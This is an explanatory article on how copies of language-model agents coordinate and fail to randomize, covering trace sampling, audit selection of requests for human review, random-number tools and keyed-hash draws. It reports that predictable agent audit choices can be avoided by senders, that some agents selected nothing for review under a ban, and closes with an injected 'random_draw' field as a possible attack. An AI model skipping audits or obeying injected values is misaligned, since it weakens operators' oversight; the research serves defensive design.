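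In their written reasoning, the models often had the right idea, to pick something obscure, but two copies that look for an obscure answer may well find the same one. The models differed more often when they were told to write a long list of valid answers first and then choose one at random. A higher temperature also helped them differ, but it led to fewer matches when matching earned the reward. Pairs of different models agreed less often in every condition.

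When Ballestero and colleagues told the models that their partner was identical to them, the models wrote more about the partner, but the results hardly changed on average. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues told agents the same thing in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), and *Theory of Scene* reports that the agents still didn't settle on a convention. We would expect this from Angluin's argument when the agents have to differ, because both agents get the same information and so can't use it to decide which of them should do what.

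Hayler and colleagues also added a self-check that makes an agent reject any arbitrary convention, one that would work equally well the other way round. This makes sense between strangers, who may have picked opposite conventions. The check can be too strict for copies of one model, since they tend to pick the same arbitrary convention anyway. In the tests of *Theory of Scene*, agents with this check succeeded in 67% of the episodes that required agreement, while agents that simply picked the most useful action succeeded in 97%.

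Agreement can also depend on details that the copies don't share. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The aim was to choose what others would choose. The main group of open models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning did not clearly improve their results. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then took the first option on the list, although the options were in random order. Copies that choose this way would agree if they saw the options in the same order, but often not otherwise.

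Experimenters guard against such habits by shuffling. In his tests with three roles, Wang changed the letters and the order of the teammates from one query to the next. Ezaki and colleagues did much the same with the two options in the group task. An operator who wants copies to agree should instead give them all the same options in the same order.

### Records that every service must keep

Engineers have long used shared identifiers to make separate programs reach the same decision. When a customer places an order online, the website may call a dozen services, each of which records what it did. Together, these records form a *trace*, which engineers use to find where something went wrong. Keeping every trace is expensive, so a company might keep only one in ten, chosen at random.

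If five services each independently kept a random tenth of their records, all five parts of a trace would survive for only one order in 100,000. The company would pay to store a tenth of everything and have almost no complete traces.

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard for such records, solves this by applying a threshold rule to the trace identifier, which is the same for every service that handles an order. Services with the same threshold therefore keep the same traces without communicating or storing earlier decisions. The standard uses only the last 56 bits of the identifier, so a timestamp at the front would not affect which traces are kept.

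Thresholds also work when services sample at different rates. If one service keeps 10% of traces and a busier one keeps 1%, and both count from the same end of the range, the first service keeps every trace that the busier one keeps. Remainders don't generally guarantee this. If one service kept identifiers divisible by three and another kept those divisible by four, they would have only a twelfth of all traces in common.

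An agent that improvises a threshold rule on a shared identifier comes close to this design. But even among Sol's groups, only 91% were unanimous when they shared an identifier. That is too low for trace sampling, where a single service that disagrees leaves a gap in the record. An ordinary program that compares two numbers avoids these disagreements entirely.

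## What restores independence and secrecy

Rewording the prompt would be the easiest way to stop agents from sharing a seed or using one that outsiders can read. If that fails, an operator has to supply random numbers from outside the model.

### Asking agents to choose independently

The group task never asked for random choices, so agents that used a shared identifier weren't breaking any instruction. To test whether asking for random choices was enough, Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt for Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash saying that each agent must participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others. The table shows the results for 64 groups of four per model.

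| Model | Unanimous groups with a shared identifier | Expected if independent | Extra loss from sharing, original prompt | Extra loss from sharing, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 61% | 18% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69% | 40% | 0.17 | 0.06 |

If half the groups had followed a single draw and the other half had chosen independently, 59% of Sol's groups and 70% of Gemini's would have been unanimous, close to the actual figures. By the same calculation, nearly nine in ten of the earlier groups, which did not have the instruction, followed a single draw. The instruction therefore reduced dependence, but a lot remained. Part of Gemini's improvement came from participating too rarely. Its expected unanimity of 40% under independent choice implies a participation rate of about 20%, and choices that are mostly "no" vary less.

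When the prompt contained the sentence asking for a one-in-three chance but no identifier, Sol participated only 3% of the time and Gemini never did, although token sampling could in principle have given each copy its own one-in-three chance. Sol had participated 24% of the time without the sentence, so adding it made Sol participate less.

Giving each agent a private identifier, which restores independence but not secrecy, helped more than the instruction did. When each agent saw its own agent_id next to a record_id shared by the whole group, losses stayed near those of groups with only private identifiers.

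### Forbidding the use of fields

An operator might instead tell agents not to use identifiers at all. In the audit task, where agents had to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, Ezaki and colleagues also told them not to base the selection on the request ID or any other field. Each of the four models then gave 96 answers without selecting a single request.

The ban stopped Sol from using identifiers. At the 1% target, Sol had selected 20 of 24 requests with low identifiers before the ban, and it selected none under the ban. But no model seems to have found another source of randomness, because all four selected nothing in 96 answers each. This is weak evidence for any single model. Half of the answers had a target of 1% and half had a target of 0.5%, so an agent that selected at random would have selected nothing in 96 answers about 49% of the time. The probability that four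 such agents would all do so is less than 6%. The same models also selected nothing in 384 answers about requests that had no identifier. If they had been selecting at random, the probability of both results together would be about 0.3%.

The ban may make an audit less effective if the agent responds by approving everything, because even a predictable selection catches people who don't know the rule.

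### Drawing without help

Foster tested six models on the simplest version of the task, choosing between two letters with stated probabilities, such as K with probability 1/4 and Q with probability 3/4. He used nine probabilities, from 1/100 to 99/100, and the task had no opponent or prize. Three models were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three had publicly available weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning).

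With reasoning but no random-number tool, the models nearly always chose the likelier letter, and split their choices almost evenly when the letters were equally likely. Their choice frequencies differed from the stated probabilities by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 points for a model that followed this pattern exactly. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen never chose the less likely letter.

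Reasoning can make this failure worse. Qwen's error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. Some models described an imaginary coin toss or die roll. A keyword search found an imagined outcome in 82% of Nemotron's replies and 65% of Gemma's. Gemma never chose the less likely letter, even when it described an imaginary draw.

Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit the choice. If the choice were truly random, an attacker who always targeted the least inspected server would succeed 75% of the time. Judging by the models' choices in 1,024 separate calls, the same attacker would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against one model and 99.9% against the other two.

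Showing a model its earlier choices brings their frequencies closer to the target probabilities but makes the choices predictable in a different way. Foster also had each model make ten decisions in a row with a list of its earlier choices. When the two letters were equally likely, five of the six models chose each about half the time, but they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent who saw one choice could usually guess the next. When one letter had a probability of one third, Gemma treated that probability as a quota and chose the letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences. Independent draws would be expected to produce exactly three in about 12 of the 48.

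### Numbers from outside

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and told them in the prompt that they could use it however they liked, or not at all. All six used it in nearly every decision, and their errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points. Even perfectly random choices would have had an error of about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the others, because the number of decisions was limited.

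Models usually picked the named letter if the number was below that letter's probability. Sometimes a model used the top of the range instead, for example picking a letter with probability 1/4 if the number was at least 3/4. Either rule gives the right rate, as long as the model chooses the rule before seeing the number.

The number can also come in the prompt. In one example from Gu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B received the number 0.6394 and had to choose from a list of seven colours, in the order red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. It multiplied the number by seven to get 4.48, rounded down to 4, and chose purple, which is item 4 when counting from zero. Versions of Qwen3 with at least four billion parameters chose among ten digits this way with no detectable bias. Drawing from a bell curve required at least eight billion parameters.

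Gu and colleagues also gave models the code of a random-number generator and a starting seed, and asked them to work out its output without running the code. For simple draws, Qwen3 models with at least four billion parameters got the output right more than 90% of the time. But when the models had to invent the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds, so their draws were biased again.

Models can follow a supplied number instead of an identifier even when nothing explains what the number is for. In the audit task, Ezaki and colleagues added a field called random_draw to requests that also had identifiers. Half of the numbers were below the target rate and half were above it. The four models followed the number in 383 of 384 answers, ignoring low identifiers when the number was high. They did so equally often when the field was called nonce, a programming term for a number used only once.

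The researchers then tried ordinary random numbers on 1,008 new requests at a target of 1%. Only six numbers were below 0.01, and every model selected all six of those requests. Overall, each model followed the number in 1,004 to 1,008 cases, but an agent that selected none of the requests would have matched it in 1,002. Selecting six out of six is also statistically compatible with a true selection rate as low as 54% for such requests.

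The earlier test gives stronger evidence on this point because it contained 192 answers with low numbers. Each answer came from a separate call, so a model had no information about how common low numbers were in the test. But those requests were short and synthetic, and Ezaki and colleagues do not claim that models would reliably select rare cases in real use.

Gemini also selected four requests whose numbers were above 0.99, as if it sometimes used the top of the range instead of the bottom. An agent that selected at both ends would review 2% of requests instead of 1%. Stating the rule in the prompt might prevent this, but the test prompts omitted it by design.

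### Agents that decline the tool

An agent may not use a random-number tool if it also has to work out for itself whether to randomize. Foster tested this with matching pennies, a game in which one player, the matcher, wins when both make the same choice. He set the matcher's prize for one of the two possible matches at two, four or eight times a base amount.

In equilibrium, the matcher chooses each option half the time, however large the prize for one of them is, because its probabilities have to keep the other player indifferent between the options, and the other player's prizes don't change. Without the tool, all six models chose the option with the large prize at least 95% of the time when that prize was eight times the base amount.

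The tool helped only some of the models. The table's second column shows how often each model drew a number when the prize was four or eight times the base amount. The other columns show how much an opponent could gain by learning the model's habits, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over all versions of the game.

| Model | Decisions with a draw | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, tool available |
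|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

For Haiku and Luna, the remaining gain is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemma drew a number in 98% of decisions when the prize was twice the base amount, but hardly ever when it was larger. At the larger prizes, two copies of Gemma playing the matcher with the same prompt therefore still made the same choice 93% to 98% of the time. Copies of Haiku, Luna and Nemotron agreed about half the time, as expected from independent random choices.

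Nemotron, by contrast, nearly always drew a random number but then used the wrong probabilities. As the player who wants to differ, it chose one option 31% of the time when the equilibrium rate was 12.5%. Because a random number can't correct a mistaken target rate, Foster suggests that operators who know the right probabilities state them as well as supplying the tool.

An audit policy already specifies its rate, so the main risk is that an agent doesn't request a random number. The operator can avoid this by putting a new one in every prompt.

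### Draws from a secret key

The simplest source of such numbers is an ordinary random-number generator in the program that calls the agent. An alternative is to compute each number from a secret key, which lets the operator recompute any number later and check whether the agent followed it. It works like this:

1. The operator generates a long random key, of at least 128 bits, and never shows it to an agent.
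2. For each decision, the program writes a label containing the task, the copy's identifier and the number of the decision, such as "audit / copy 7 / decision 12".
3. The program feeds the key and the label into a *keyed hash function*, such as HMAC-SHA-256. Its output looks random to anyone without the key, even someone who has seen the outputs for many other labels.
4. The program reads the first eight hexadecimal digits of the output as a whole number and divides it by 2³², the number of possible values. If the digits are 4e10c2a9, the result is about 0.305.
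5. The agent acts if this fraction is below the target rate. At a target of one third, it acts.

In symbols, with *H* for the first 32 bits of the hash,

*U* = *H*(key, task / copy / decision) / 2³²

Without separators in the label, copy 1's decision 12 and copy 11's decision 2 would both be labeled with the digits 112 and get the same draw.

Each ingredient prevents a different failure:

| Missing ingredient | What happens |
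|---|---|
| Copy's identifier | All copies get the same number for the same decision |
| Decision's number | A copy gets the same number every time |
| Secret key | Anyone who knows the labels can compute every number |
| Task | The same copies act in one task and in the next |

The secret matters most when someone wants to avoid selection. A true 1% audit would catch at least one of 300 requests with probability 95%. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that if a sender knew which identifiers Sol tends to select and avoided them, this probability would be at most 67% over the same 300 requests, even if Sol selected the remaining identifiers at the highest rate consistent with the data. If selection used a hash with no key, a sender who could choose identifiers would never be caught, because they could compute the result for each identifier and submit only those that would not be selected.

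The program has to count the decisions itself, because an agent that doesn't remember earlier decisions can't. It also has to store the count where restoring a virtual machine won't reset it. If an operator restores a snapshot that contains both the key and the count, the program will repeat the draws it made after the snapshot.

The operator has to decide whether a retry reuses the original random number. If a program repeats a request only because the connection failed, it should reuse the number so that the request doesn't get a second chance to be selected. A repeated call that is meant to be a new decision, like the absent-minded driver's second exit, needs a new number.

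### Separate experiments with separate salts

An operator may want the same draw every time, as the support desk did when it tested two reply templates. The program can then leave out the decision's number and use the customer's identifier instead of the copy's. If several agents have to agree, they can all use the identifier of the record they are working on.

The label still has to include the name of the task. Suppose a website tests a new button colour on half of its users and a new price on half, and selects both halves by hashing the user number in the same way. Everyone who sees the new colour will also see the new price, so the company can't tell which change affected sales. If it adds "colour" to the user number before hashing for one test and "price" for the other, about a quarter of users will see each of the four combinations.

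An added string like this is a *salt*. PlanOut, a system for online experiments that Eytan Bakshy, Dean Eckles and Michael Bernstein presented in 2014, addresses this problem. Ezaki and colleagues cite their work for hashing inputs specific to each experiment, which keeps a user's assignment stable within one experiment and independent of their assignments in other experiments.

Those salts can be public if users have no reason to predict their group, but an audit needs a secret one.

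### What remains untested

None of these studies tested a secret salt with agents, but Foster used a similar scheme to generate the numbers for his tool. His program derived each draw from a master seed, an identifier for the decision and the draw's position within that decision, so he could replay every draw afterwards. The model never saw the seed. Foster later published the master seeds so that others could reproduce his experiment, but an audit would need to keep them secret.

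Ezaki and colleagues also suggest letting a program make the selection instead of the agent. The program would compare the number with 0.01 to decide whether to send the request to a reviewer. They did not test this either, but its reliability would depend on ordinary software, so operators would not need to measure how each new model interprets a number. This works only when the operator knows in advance which decisions should be random. An agent that discovers during a task that it should randomize would still have to request a random number.

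There are also no tests against a sender who tries to cheat. The models followed an unexplained number in the request almost every time, so a customer might be able to write "random_draw: 0.73" in a message and have the agent mistake it for the operator's number. An operator who supplies draws through the prompt should therefore keep them separate from any text a customer can write, and test what the agent does when it sees two draws.
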